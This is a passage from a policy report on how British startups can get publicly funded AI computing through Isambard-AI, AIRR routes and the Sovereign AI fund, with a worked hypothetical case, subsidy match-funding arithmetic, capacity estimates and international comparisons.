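Larkmere, a hypothetical company with eight employees, wants to train a model to predict which new alloys will resist corrosion. It has been renting a few chips from a cloud company and applies for Rapid Access in January.

Larkmere asks for a start date a month away and needs that time to adapt its software. Isambard-AI's main processors use the Arm design, whereas most cloud servers use x86, so software that Larkmere compiled for its old machines will not run. Its engineers also use Docker, a common tool for packaging software, which Isambard-AI does not support, so they have to convert their packages to another format. If they left this work until the award began, it could easily take up two of their 12 or so weeks.

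Once the project starts, Larkmere's 20,000 GPU hours appear in its account as 5,000 node hours, because Bristol measures usage in nodes of four GPUs. The team trains several small versions of its model. Each runs on 64 GPUs for a day and uses 1,536 GPU hours. The larger versions make better predictions, which is the evidence Larkmere will need to show that more computing would help.

After ten weeks, Larkmere has used 18,500 hours and asks for the top-up. If UKRI agrees quickly, Larkmere has about two weeks to use 10,000 more, which means running 30 chips day and night. If it had reached the 90% mark only a week before the end, it would have needed about 60 chips. A company that wants the top-up should therefore use its initial allocation early.

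The full model needs 400,000 GPU hours, and now Larkmere has to wait for a large call. UKRI doesn't limit how many Rapid Access applications a company can make, so Larkmere could apply for another small project in the meantime, if the subsidy rules allow.

Suppose UKRI then opens a call on the same terms as the one in July. Larkmere submits a proposal with its test results and reviews five others. Its own proposal reaches the top tier and is picked in the draw. The 12-month award would keep about 46 chips running throughout. Even if the deadline fell on the day its test project ended, the large award would start more than five months after Larkmere first applied. With no call in sight, the real wait could be much longer.

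### Serving customers

Larkmere now has a finished model and wants to sell predictions to steelmakers. It cannot run that service on Isambard-AI, because Rapid Access covers only feasibility studies, industrial research and experimental development before a product goes on the market. The larger calls are also for research and development.

Isambard-AI would also be poorly suited to running a live service. Customers expect an answer within seconds, at any hour, but a program on Isambard-AI might have to wait in a queue before it could start, and would then have to stop after 24 hours at most. A cloud company's server can stay on for as long as the startup pays for it.

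The July cloud credits would have let startups avoid the queue, but the government offered them for research and development, as it does supercomputer time. Companies can use public computing to study inference, and Doubleword, one of Sovereign AI's first six recipients, develops ways to make inference cheaper. But a startup should expect to pay for the computing that serves its customers, and that bill grows as the product succeeds.

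Some companies can leave the cost of running their models to their customers. Cosine is using its award to train a coding model, and its customers, including defence companies, can run its system on their own computers. Larkmere's customers are steelmakers and may not have suitable machines. If so, Larkmere will have to rent chips and include the cost in its prices. It must also copy the model and its data to other storage before the project ends, because Bristol does not back up anything on the supercomputer.

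## Which firms qualify, and on what conditions?

The published rules for public computing don't test who owns a company, although ministers call the firms they want to help "homegrown". A firm needs a British registration or a British research team, and on some routes it also has to be small. Foreign-owned firms can therefore qualify, and Sovereign AI appears to have backed several. The financial condition is often harder to meet. On the routes run by UKRI, a startup has to spend its own money on the project as well as using the free computing, and for a large award the sum can exceed what a small team spends in a year.

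### What counts as homegrown

Every AIRR project must take place in the UK and aim to produce benefits there, according to the UK government. The other conditions vary by route.

| Route | Link to the UK | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK-registered business | Any |
| Rapid Access | UK-registered business | Micro, small or medium-sized |
| AI open access call | UK-based researchers and AI developers | Subsidy limits given for micro, small and medium-sized firms |
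| Cloud pilot | UK-registered business | Small or medium-sized |
| Sovereign AI computing | Substantive AI research and development in the UK | Startups |
| Sovereign AI research contracts | UK-registered business building AI in the UK | Startups and small or medium-sized firms |

The research contracts are part of a newer scheme in which public bodies pay startups to build AI for them. Sovereign AI offers up to £180 million for these contracts, up from £100 million in September, and lets suppliers keep their intellectual property.

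UK registration proves little about where a company comes from. People anywhere in the world can set up a UK company for a small fee, and the British subsidiary of a foreign group has a Companies House number like any other UK firm. The Gateway route is open to businesses of any size (UKRI, 2025), so the British arm of a multinational could apply.

The size limit on Rapid Access is more likely to exclude such a company. UKRI (2025) refers applicants to the government's company accounts guidance, under which a small company broadly has up to 50 employees and a medium-sized one up to 250, with further limits on turnover and assets.

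Sovereign AI's test is harder to meet with paperwork alone, because an applicant needs researchers as well as an address in Britain, but its headquarters and shareholders can be elsewhere. Odyssey, one of the first six firms to get computing time, has operations in California. The UK government stressed that Odyssey's founders, Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke, are British and that the company keeps a "significant UK team".

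The fund has been just as relaxed when buying shares. In May it invested in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines. The press release, *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British founded AI company*, described Isomorphic as "London-founded and headquartered". The description is accurate, but Alphabet, Google's American parent, created the company.

Darling reports in *Who owns the future?* that more than one in three of the companies the fund had backed by the summer were US-owned. His campaign group, The New Contract, obtained the figure through freedom of information requests. The fund had announced only about ten companies by then, so this is roughly four firms. Darling does not name them or define ownership. The definition matters because a startup can become US-owned without leaving London. Some American investors prefer to buy shares in a US parent company, which the founders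 set up to own the British one.

### Can a supported firm move or be sold abroad?

Darling also reports that the government attached no conditions to these investments. He argues that this leaves the state helpless if a firm relocates or sells itself to an American technology giant. He is probably right about relocation, but he goes too far on sales, because ministers can block some of them under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Buyers must notify ministers before taking more than a quarter of a company in certain sensitive fields, including parts of AI and computer hardware. However, ministers can block a deal only to protect national security, and this power covers every company in those fields, whether or not the state has helped it.

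The fund's shares give it little additional control over the firms. It rarely invests more than £10 million, and DSIT treats the individual amounts as commercially sensitive in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. When Fractile raised money in November at a valuation of over £5 billion, £10 million would have bought at most 0.2% of the company. A shareholder that small can't normally stop a sale, and founders and large investors can often force it to sell along with them.

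Sovereign AI has chosen to rely on persuasion. Its *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) argues that early money and a package of state support will give companies "roots" in Britain and attract the private capital that keeps them there. One argument for this approach is that a strong startup has other investors to choose from, and would probably refuse a fund that wanted a veto over its sale, or charge it more for the shares.

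That argument is weaker for computing. A startup has few other places to get a million free GPU hours, so the government could ask for more in return, such as a promise to keep the trained model or the research team in Britain for some years. The published guidance contains no such condition, although a company's offer letter might. The requirement to work in the UK covers only the project, so a company could finish its training run in Bristol and then move abroad.

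The state obtained a right of first refusal on future investment from some of the first six computing recipients. The holder of such a right usually waits until the company has agreed terms with a new investor, then has a fixed period to invest on the same terms. Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups* names Prima Mente, Doubleword, Cosine, Cursive and Odyssey as having agreed to one, but not the sixth recipient, Twig Bio.

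The value of these rights depends on details the fund does not appear to have published, especially how much of a funding round each right covers. Suppose a startup raises £10 million by selling a fifth of its shares, and the right covers a tenth of the round. The fund could pay £1 million for 2% of the company. If the company later tripled in value, the fund would make a £2 million profit, slightly less than the estimated value of an average award in the first round of awards. A right to the whole funding round might put off other investors, who would spend weeks assessing a company and then lose the investment to the fund.

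A right to invest would not let the fund block a takeover, so it would not keep a company British-owned. There is also no public sign that the fund has used the right to invest. The share purchases it had announced by early December did not include any of the five companies.

### What Sovereign AI looks for

The fund's priority areas are broad. In Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, "compute and infrastructure" covers new kinds of chip, including chips that calculate with light, and the software that makes them work together. Under "foundation models" (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks), the fund wants designs and training methods that do not need a hyperscaler's budget. It favours health because Britain has a single national health service with data on the whole population. In scientific discovery, it wants tools that other researchers will depend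 on, for example to design materials or proteins. In trust and safety, it is interested in ways to test and monitor AI in fields such as finance and defence.

These areas exclude little beyond consumer apps and routine business software, so the four criteria have to do most of the sorting. The fund's descriptions of the winners give some idea of what each one means:

- **Strategic relevance** means building on an existing British strength. The government cited Prima Mente's research with Oxford, Imperial and Edinburgh universities.
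- **A path to scale** means a credible route from prototype to industry, which is how the government described Twig Bio's plan.
- **Technical quality and ambition** seem to depend partly on the founders' records. The case for Cursive rested on its founders' senior roles at Google DeepMind and on how few laboratories work on the same problem.
- **Real need for computing** means that a shortage of chips is what holds the company back. A startup that mainly lacks customers or data should fail here.

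The need for computing may be the hardest of the four to judge from outside. In November the fund gave money and supercomputer time to Potential Sciences, which simulates chemistry from the laws of physics. Its founder, Hatem Helal, said in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) that with code 100 times more efficient, a company's first funding round can pay for work that once took a dedicated data centre. Such efficiency is a good reason to invest, but it makes the need for free supercomputer time less obvious, though it may also allow much bigger experiments.

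Companies that accept the fund's money or computing also undergo due diligence, the checks an investor makes before a deal. Sovereign AI doesn't list the checks, but it says it expects companies to comply with all applicable laws, though it names only UK copyright law.

UK copyright law already binds these companies, but it covers more of what they do if they train on a British supercomputer rather than a foreign one. Training involves copying large amounts of text, images or other data, and copyright law generally applies where the copying happens. In 2025 Getty Images dropped part of its London case against the AI developer Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. A startup that trains on Isambard-AI is clearly training in the UK. The exception Parliament created in 2014 for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company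 building a product will often need licences.

### How much a startup must spend itself

Free computing is a form of public support, and the Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits how far the state can help one business at the expense of its competitors. UKRI applies the Act by capping the share of a project's costs that free computing can cover, and the company must pay the rest.

The cap depends on the company's size and how close the work is to the market. Industrial research seeks new knowledge that could lead to a product, and UKRI treats it the same way as a feasibility study. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product. It gets less help because subsidising it is more likely to distort competition.

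| Size of company | Maximum share, industrial research | Own spending per £1 million of computing | Maximum share, experimental development | Own spending per £1 million of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | £0.43 million | 45% | £1.22 million |
| Medium-sized | 60% | £0.67 million | 35% | £1.86 million |
| Large | 50% | £1 million | 25% | £3 million |

The limits for micro, small and medium-sized firms are the same in Gateway, Rapid Access and the *AI open access call*. Large firms can't use Rapid Access. UKRI gives the limits for large firms in its Gateway guidance.

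A company works out its own share by dividing the value of the computing by the maximum percentage, then subtracting the value of the computing. If £1 million is 70% of the total, the total is about £1.43 million and the company pays £0.43 million. If £1 million is 45%, the total is about £2.22 million and the company pays £1.22 million. Moving a project from the 70% category to the 45% category almost triples a small firm's bill.

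The company spends this money on the project rather than paying it to the government. UKRI particularly welcomes spending on software development and AI training for staff. For most startups, the main cost is engineers' pay.

UKRI's guidance does not give a price per GPU hour, so an applicant cannot calculate its share from the published rules. The only official guide appears to be Sovereign AI's valuation of its first awards, which works out at about £4.67 per GPU hour. Officials may use a different rate for subsidy purposes.

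Larkmere, the hypothetical eight-person company, wanted 400,000 GPU hours to train its alloy model. At £4.67 an hour, the award is worth £1.87 million. Larkmere would have to spend £0.8 million of its own if the work counts as industrial research and £2.28 million if it counts as experimental development. If its employees cost £80,000 each and work on the project all year, its staff costs would be only £640,000. Without other eligible costs, Larkmere could accept no more than about 320,000 hours for industrial research, or 112,000 for experimental development.

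If officials halved the value they assign to an hour of computing, the same payroll would support twice as many hours. A startup that needs a lot of computing would therefore benefit from a low official valuation of its award.

Rapid Access is much easier to match. At the same rate, a small firm needs £40,000 for industrial research or £114,000 for experimental development. Three months of Larkmere's payroll would cover either.

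Applicants must also declare earlier subsidies. UKRI can't advise on individual cases, so it tells applicants who are unsure of their obligations to take independent legal advice. EU state aid rules still apply in limited circumstances under the Windsor Framework, the agreement on trade with Northern Ireland.

For the cloud pilot, BIST planned to use a "streamlined route" for research subsidies. Officials who meet the route's ready-made conditions do not have to assess each award against the Act's principles. The *Cloud access call* contains no percentages of its own and refers companies to the guidance for that route.

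Sovereign AI's position is less clear. When the fund buys shares on terms that a private investor would accept, the purchase doesn't count as a subsidy, so the fund has a legal reason to insist on commercial terms. Free computing for startups may count as one, however. The fund says its awards are "not a grant programme", but the Act covers help in kind as well as cash, and the government says all AIRR routes comply with it. The fund does not appear to have published any percentage limits. If UKRI's limits for small firms applied, Cosine would have to spend £1 million alongside its 500,000 hours if the work were industrial research, or £2.9 million if it were experimental development.

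### The first seven companies

When Sovereign AI announced its first awards in April, it was also talking to about 30 other firms about access to AIRR.

Callosum, the company that received investment, was founded by Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg, who both have Cambridge PhDs. Its software splits an AI task into parts and sends each to the model and chip that suit it best, so customers could avoid running everything on expensive GPUs. In August, Callosum closed a $100 million first round that was led by the London investor Atomico and included the fund, according to UKTN's *Callosum raises £73.5m to redefine how humanity computes* (2026).

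Two of the computing recipients work in biology. Prima Mente trains models on DNA and on the processes that switch genes on and off, to understand diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. Twig Bio is building CANOPY, a model for designing microbe strains that manufacture ingredients. The company produced the training data in its own automated laboratory.

Doubleword compresses and optimises trained models so that they cost less to run, and it lets government and other regulated customers run and audit them in their own secure systems. Cursive is developing agents that keep learning from the work they do, whereas most models stop learning once their training ends. Odyssey builds "world models", which use sights, sounds and words to learn how an environment behaves. A robot or a military simulator could use one to predict what happens next.

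Most of these companies fit the criteria well because they need a lot of computing power before they can sell much. But only Cosine and Doubleword have a product whose main appeal is that customers can avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The others are sovereign mostly in that British researchers do the work.

### Cosine's Lumen Sovereign

Cosine is using its award to build Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model, meaning one that can compete with the world's best. Alistair Pullen, Yang Li and Sam Stenner founded the company in 2022. It had raised only $8 million by June, according to The Next Web's *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (2026). Its existing coding models handle more than 38 programming languages, including COBOL and Ada, which many old banking and defence systems still use.

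Cosine is targeting organisations that cannot send their data to an American cloud. The law may bar a defence contractor from sending classified designs there, or a bank from sending its money-laundering alerts. Lumen Sovereign is supposed to run entirely on the customer's own computers, even if those have no connection to outside networks. City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* also lists cybersecurity, legal document review and clinical trial coordination among the planned uses.

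The company announced the project on the day of Starmer's speech, with partners including BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems and Babcock. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK's first sovereign frontier AI model* also lists the drug company Haleon and the Alan Turing Institute, and Vodafone Business joined in July. The partners signed memoranda of understanding, not orders, agreeing to help define the model's uses, security requirements and governance. The London Stock Exchange Group described its role as taking part in "the design phase" (*LSEG's Accelerating trusted AI adoption (2026)*). The list is good evidence that large institutions worry about depending on American AI, but much weaker evidence that they will pay for this alternative.

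Cosine's technical description suggests that it will build on an existing model, although press reports said it would build the model from scratch. In *Building Lumen Sovereign UK industry coalition*, Cosine plans to take a "known-good" design and "upcycle" it to a larger size through "continual pre-training". AI developers normally use those terms for enlarging an already trained model and training it further.

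Cosine's computing budget also suggests that it is building on an existing model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours, on comparable Nvidia chips, to train its V3 model from scratch in 2024. Cosine has 500,000 GPU hours for a model that does more calculation for each word. That could be enough to improve an existing model substantially, but it is very little for training a competitive model of this size from scratch. If Cosine is starting from another company's model, customers who want to know where every part came from will care a great deal whose model it is.

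Lumen Sovereign is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each fragment of text. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* sets out a plan for 192 to 256 experts, with six used at a time. The enlarged model would have 1 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but would use only 49.2 billion at once. It would therefore store a great deal of knowledge while needing about a twentieth of the calculation required if every parameter were active.

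The customer still has to hold the whole model in memory. At one byte per parameter, that takes a terabyte, or more than a dozen GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A bank can afford this, but a hospital department might not be able to. Cosine also plans a version with 200 billion parameters, according to its *Sovereign AI you control*.

After enlarging the model, Cosine intends to train it first on examples of good coding work and then on long programming tasks, rewarding it when the code runs correctly. This suits its existing business. It is less obvious how the same training would make the model good at investigating money laundering or reviewing contracts, although Cosine says it also has data from more than 30 kinds of regulated work.

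Cosine's timetable is tight. In July it still aimed to finish the model by the end of 2026, according to its *Shaping Britain's sovereign AI Lumen public input* (2026). Its roadmap gives partners early access in the last quarter of 2026 and schedules the commercial launch for the first quarter of 2027, so reports of a deployment in 2026 can refer only to trials by partners. Cosine does not appear to have released the model or any test results by early December.

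### Who has got in since

The fund has since moved towards bigger and better-known companies. Besides Isomorphic, it invested in Ineffable Intelligence, which is working with Nvidia on reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by trial and error (*NVIDIA's How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*). The British Business Bank invested in Ineffable too. Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* also lists CuspAI, which designs new materials, and OLIX, which designs chips.

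Fractile is the clearest exception to the fund's brief to back early-stage companies. The Cabinet Office says the company's November round raised more than £500 million from investors including CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund. Even £10 million from Sovereign AI would have been less than 2% of the round, so the round is very unlikely to have depended on the fund's money. The government may still gain from a closer relationship with a company whose chips it is buying.

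Later that month the fund and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, another state investor, jointly invested in Agon, which develops autonomous defence systems. Agon raised $70 million at a $450 million valuation, and the size of the state's contribution is undisclosed, according to Wraight (2026) in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*.

Two smaller deals are more relevant to startups that mainly want computing. The security company Augur received investment and supercomputer access in October, according to Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026), and Potential Sciences received both in November. By then the fund had closed its initial round for computing. Both companies may have applied earlier, but since the summer the fund appears to have announced computing awards only to companies in which it also bought shares.

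## How much computing is on offer, and is it enough?

If startups get a fifth of AIRR, they will have about 10 million GPU hours a year to share. That would cover ten awards of the maximum size, or about 20 of the average size in the first round. It is enough for a few companies to train good specialised models, for example in biology. It is far too little to train a general model that competes with the leading American ones, and even a full year of the whole of Isambard-AI would not be enough for one company to do that.

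### The startups' share

Running all year, Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips can supply at most 47.7 million GPU hours. The government has not published the startups' share, but press reports put it at about a tenth of AIRR. On Isambard-AI alone, that would be 4.8 million hours a year, or 9.5 million after the doubling announced in June.

Calculating from the value of the access gives a similar answer. Digital Watch valued it at around £20 million a year before the doubling, which buys about 4.3 million GPU hours at Sovereign AI's valuation of about £4.67 per hour. The £20 million is not an official figure, though, and the real share may be larger.

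These figures are based on every chip working every hour of the year. In practice, staff take chips offline for repairs and updates, and other chips sit idle while the scheduling software gathers enough of them for a large job. If Isambard-AI delivered 90% of its theoretical chip-hours, the doubled share would be 8.6 million.

Zenith, at Cambridge, could add about 5 million GPU-hours a year to the supply. Its operators do not appear to have published the number of chips, but it can be calculated from two sources. TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists the machine with 156,672 cores, a total that includes the computing units inside each GPU. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, each node has eight AMD GPUs and 128 ordinary processor cores. Each GPU has 256 computing units, so a node counts as 2,176 cores and the listed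 machine has exactly 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs.

Zenith may have more than the 576 chips listed in the TOP500 ranking, because operators sometimes enter only part of a machine. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, puts Zenith's performance at roughly six times Dawn's, but 576 of the new chips have less than twice Dawn's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Either the sixfold figure refers to less precise arithmetic, which the new chips do much faster, or Zenith has more chips than the ranking shows. Capacity, a trade publication, reported that Zenith also includes the system one place higher in the ranking, which would double the chip count, but TOP500 lists that system as Sunrise, a separate machine at the fusion research site in Culham.

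AIRR may not get all of Zenith's hours either, because a second public programme, the National Compute Resource, helped pay for the machine. Zenith did little for startups in 2026, since it did not open to early users until August and UKRI did not add it to the Gateway route until 15 October.

Over a full year, the two corrections roughly cancel out. Isambard-AI and 576 Zenith chips would supply 52.8 million hours in theory and 47.5 million at 90% availability. The startups' one-fifth share of that is again 9.5 million. An hour on a Zenith chip can do up to two and a half times as much work as an hour on Isambard-AI. At that rate, the startups' share would be worth about 11 million Isambard-AI hours.

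The first six awards used about 3 million hours. If the doubled share applied throughout the fund's first year, about 6.5 million would remain, enough for 13 more awards of average size.

Until the government adds capacity, the doubling takes about 4.8 million hours a year from other users, enough for 480 Gateway awards. Scientific projects compete for the same chips, and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* let them request more than any startup gets from the fund. Demand from academics is likely to grow, because the UK government warned in July 2025 that most public research computing systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

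### Requests for 67 million hours

By June, startups had sent the fund over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU hours in total. That is seven times their doubled share for a year, and all of Isambard-AI would take about 17 months to supply it.

Requests are a poor measure of need, however. The hours are free, so applicants lose nothing by asking for a generous margin. A small request might count against an applicant, because the criteria in Sovereign AI's *Procurement* include a "material compute requirement". Some applicants will have had weak projects or too little data to use the hours, and others would have rented chips if the state had turned them down. Companies had also been waiting for a scheme like this, so the first three months probably included a backlog. Multiplying 67 million by four would therefore give a poor estimate of annual demand.

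The average request was about a third of the 1-million-hour limit, so at most about a third of applicants could have asked for the full amount.

The requests also leave out some real needs. Because requests were capped, they don't show how much computing the most ambitious companies wanted. The scheme doesn't cover the computing that companies need to serve their customers, and firms that expected to be rejected may not have applied.

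If half the applications had no merit and the other half needed only half the hours they requested, demand would still be about 17 million hours, well above the startups' doubled share for a whole year. The shortage therefore looks real, although nobody can say how large it is without knowing how many rejected applications were good. Sovereign AI described what the applicants were building, from drug discovery platforms to cybersecurity tools, but did not publish how many met its standard.

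### What a million GPU hours can train

The maximum award, 1 million GPU hours, is enough to run about 230 GPUs continuously for six months. The size of the model they can train depends on their speed.

The government's exaFLOPS figures overstate that speed. Dividing 21 exaFLOPS by Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips gives almost 4,000 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is close to Nvidia's highest figure for the GH200, which the chip reaches only with 8-bit numbers and a technique that skips half the calculations. In 16-bit arithmetic, its peak is about 990 trillion operations per second.

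Real training is slower still, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. A well-run job might achieve 40% of the peak, or about 400 trillion operations per second per chip. At that rate, a million GPU hours would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

AI developers use a simple rule to convert operations into a size of model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

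Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training data. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction. The other four or so are used to work backwards through the model and calculate how each parameter should change. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 30 billion × 8 trillion operations, almost exactly what the largest award provides.

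A company could choose a different balance between model size and training data. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Here that would mean a model of about 110 billion parameters trained on 2.2 trillion tokens. Startups often prefer a smaller model trained on more data, because it costs less to run each time a customer uses it.

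The rule gives an upper limit, because developers also need many hours for trial runs, failed runs and further training after the main run. If these took half the award, the company could train its 30-billion-parameter model on only 4 trillion tokens.

The table compares the largest award with some well-known training runs. The figures for DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 come from applying the rule to the sizes their developers reported.

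| Training run | Operations | Number of maximum awards |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale (2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 |
| **One award of 1 million GPU hours** | **1.4 × 10²⁴** | **1** |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 |
| Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 27 |
| **All of Isambard-AI for a year** | **6.8 × 10²⁵** | **48** |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), as estimated by the research group Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 350 |

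Even if it did nothing else, Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to match the amount of computing that Epoch AI estimates went into training Grok 4. That model came out in July 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may well have needed more, though their developers rarely disclose the figures.

The difference in hardware is just as large. xAI had about 200,000 GPUs in its Memphis data centre in 2025, compared with the 230 that a British startup could run for six months. The UK government noted in its roadmap that companies in the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Europe were building AI campuses that would each use more than a gigawatt of power. The government's planned £750 million supercomputer will use 20 to 30 megawatts, so each of those campuses would use at least 30 times as much power.

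Expanding AIRR is unlikely to close this gap. The government plans to increase AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030, but in the same roadmap it expected demand for computing at the frontier of AI to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. It gave no starting year for that forecast, which may be much too high, but a twentyfold increase would fall behind even if demand grew only 100-fold.

### Which startups can use it

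The computing on offer suits biology well. A single maximum award would have been enough to train ESM3, which was among the largest protein models of its time. Prima Mente is using its hours to develop Pleiades 2, which combines five types of biological data, according to NVIDIA. Fields like this are often limited by a lack of good laboratory data, which extra computing cannot replace.

The awards also suit companies that adapt an existing model to a narrow purpose, since someone else has already paid for most of the training. Cosine seems to be doing this with Lumen Sovereign. If the GPUs run at 40% of peak speed, Cosine's 500,000 GPU hours would be enough to train the model's active parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens, a sixth of what DeepSeek used for V3.

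Research on efficiency may make the best use of each hour of computing time, because savings found on a few dozen chips can apply to thousands. Hazell reports that Doubleword runs models on Isambard-AI for 90–95% less than other leading providers, and loads them 70 times faster. Hazell works for the centre that operates the machine, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, has published the same cost figure. Nobody appears to have published a fair test, in which independent engineers would run the same models with the same response times.

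AIRR is a poor fit for a startup that wants to build a general model like the leading chatbots. The award could be enough to build a convincing prototype, and investors might then fund the rest. But the company's next model would probably need ten times as much computing, and the one after that ten times more again, so it would outgrow AIRR almost at once. It would do better to negotiate early with a commercial provider than to design its software around AIRR.

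### Owning machines or renting them

The government plans to add capacity both by building machines and by buying time on commercial ones. Owning is cheaper if the machine stays busy. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, which would buy 48 million GPU hours at £4.67 an hour, about what the machine can supply in a year. At £2 an hour, a more competitive price, it would buy a little over two years' supply. Electricity and staff add to the cost of owning, but a supercomputer usually lasts about five years, long enough for owning to remain comfortably cheaper.

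Ownership also lets the state decide who uses the chips in an emergency, and gives researchers many closely connected chips in one place. But the state cannot exchange chips it has bought, and Isambard-AI's were already a generation old when Zenith opened.

Rented capacity is available sooner, and a company can choose the chips that suit its software. The government can also spread the work over many small projects, or stop paying when demand falls. But it has to accept the provider's prices and terms, and it owns no machine when the contract ends. Much of the money is likely to go to American companies, which dominate the cloud market.

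The planned cloud contract is worth an estimated £208 million without VAT. At £4.67 an hour, that would buy about 45 million GPU hours, slightly less than Isambard-AI provides in a year. A large customer should be able to negotiate a lower price. The government hasn't said how much of this capacity startups will get.

### How other countries supply their companies

Canada helps companies rent computing power through the *AI Compute Access Fund*, run by its industry department, ISED. The fund has up to C$300 million (about £160 million) for companies with fewer than 500 employees. It pays two-thirds of the cost of cloud computing from Canadian providers and half the cost from foreign ones. Eligible projects use between C$100,000 and C$5 million of cloud computing over up to three years. The higher rate gives companies a reason to choose Canadian providers.

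At £4.67 an hour, the largest Canadian project would get about 580,000 GPU hours, a little over half the British maximum. But the Canadian fund could support 90 projects of that size if they all used Canadian providers, while the British fund could make nine or ten maximum awards a year.

The Canadian and British terms suit different companies. Canada pays at most two-thirds of a startup's cloud bill, and the startup must find the rest in cash. UKRI pays a similar share, up to 70% for small firms doing industrial research, but it counts all of a project's costs, so a British startup can meet its part with salaries it was going to pay anyway. Canadian applicants must also have revenue or have reached at least a Series A round, which rules out many of the very young companies that the British routes accept. Some Canadian recipients may have to repay the money.

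Canada has not solved the access problem either. Its fund took applications until 31 July 2025, and the fund's website still lists it as closed.

Like Britain, the European Union relies mainly on public machines. Its AI Factories are supercomputing centres with staff who help companies use them, and the EU had chosen 19 by October 2025. Startups and other small companies can use them for free. They can ask for up to 5,000 GPU hours to try a machine, up to 50,000 through a fast route, or more through regular competitions. Businesses in Britain can use some of this capacity too, because the UK belongs to EuroHPC, the partnership that runs the scheme. A British startup that has missed the latest AIRR call could check the European calls instead.

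India subsidises access to privately owned chips. By late 2025, cloud companies had made about 38,000 GPUs available through the government's IndiaAI Mission, at an average of about 65 rupees (55p) an hour. The government covers up to 40% of the cost for eligible users. The scheme has seven times as many chips as Isambard-AI, although some are less powerful and they serve a much larger country. Users pay for every hour, which discourages them from asking for more than they need. The price also suggests that £4.67 is a generous valuation of a British GPU hour.

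Britain gives a few companies a lot of free computing, while Canada and India pay part of the bill for more companies. The British approach makes sense if officials can identify the best companies early. Otherwise, a partial subsidy is safer, because companies show how much they value the computing by paying for some of it.

### The call for £20 billion

In an open letter to Burnham and Narayan on 28 September, a group of technology executives asked the government to spend far more on British AI infrastructure, at least £20 billion over five years (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). Cosine coordinated the letter, and senior figures from BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria signed it.

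The money would go towards computing, electricity, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industries. The signatories also want easier planning rules and a fast route for urgent public purchases of British AI (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). They asked for a "Sovereign AI Capability Plan" within 90 days and a ten-year cross-party strategy.

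The proposed £20 billion is ten times the £2 billion that the government has committed to public computing until 2030. It would average £4 billion a year, whereas the government expects to spend a little over £300 million on AIRR in 2029. The comparison is not exact, because the £20 billion includes purchase guarantees and joint investment with companies, so the state might not pay all of it.

At Isambard-AI's cost of about £41,000 per chip, £20 billion would pay for almost 500,000 chips if the government spent it on nothing else. That would be a serious national resource, comparable with a large American company's data-centre campus. But £20 billion is a small sum by the industry's standards, since the hyperscalers planned to spend about that much every month in 2025.

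Many of the signatories would gain from the programme. Cosine wants the state to back British models and is building one with free public computing, with BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech listed among its partners. BT is also building data centres for sovereign AI with the British company Nscale, and HPE supplied Isambard-AI. Kainos and Sopra Steria sell technology services to the public sector. These companies know what the infrastructure costs and where the delays are, so their evidence is useful, but they are also asking for a programme that would buy their products. Press accounts of the letter contain no breakdown of the £20 billion or estimate of how much computing it would provide.

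HPE's position is awkward because, according to Hazell, its UK and Ireland managing director Matt Harris argued in June that Britain could not outspend the hyperscalers and should rely on better strategy. He recommended smart regulation and faster decisions, which cost much less than £20 billion.

The shortage of computing hours for startups does not by itself justify a £20 billion programme. Granting every request the fund received by June, including the weak ones, would cost about £313 million at £4.67 an hour. The justification has to come from the needs of other users, such as defence and the health service, or from a decision to compete in training frontier models.

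The government does not appear to have replied to the letter, and no independent body seems to have assessed the figure. If the 90 days run from the letter's publication, the signatories' deadline for a plan is 27 December.

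## How does the government's promise to buy new AI chips work?

The government promised to buy AI chips that were not yet on the market, provided they performed well enough. On 6 December 2026 it committed £146.8 million to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, which design hardware for running trained models. It has not published how well the chips must perform or how much each company will get. The commitment probably matters most to Lumai, because each of the other two had already raised far more from private investors than an average contract would be worth.

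### Paying only for chips that work

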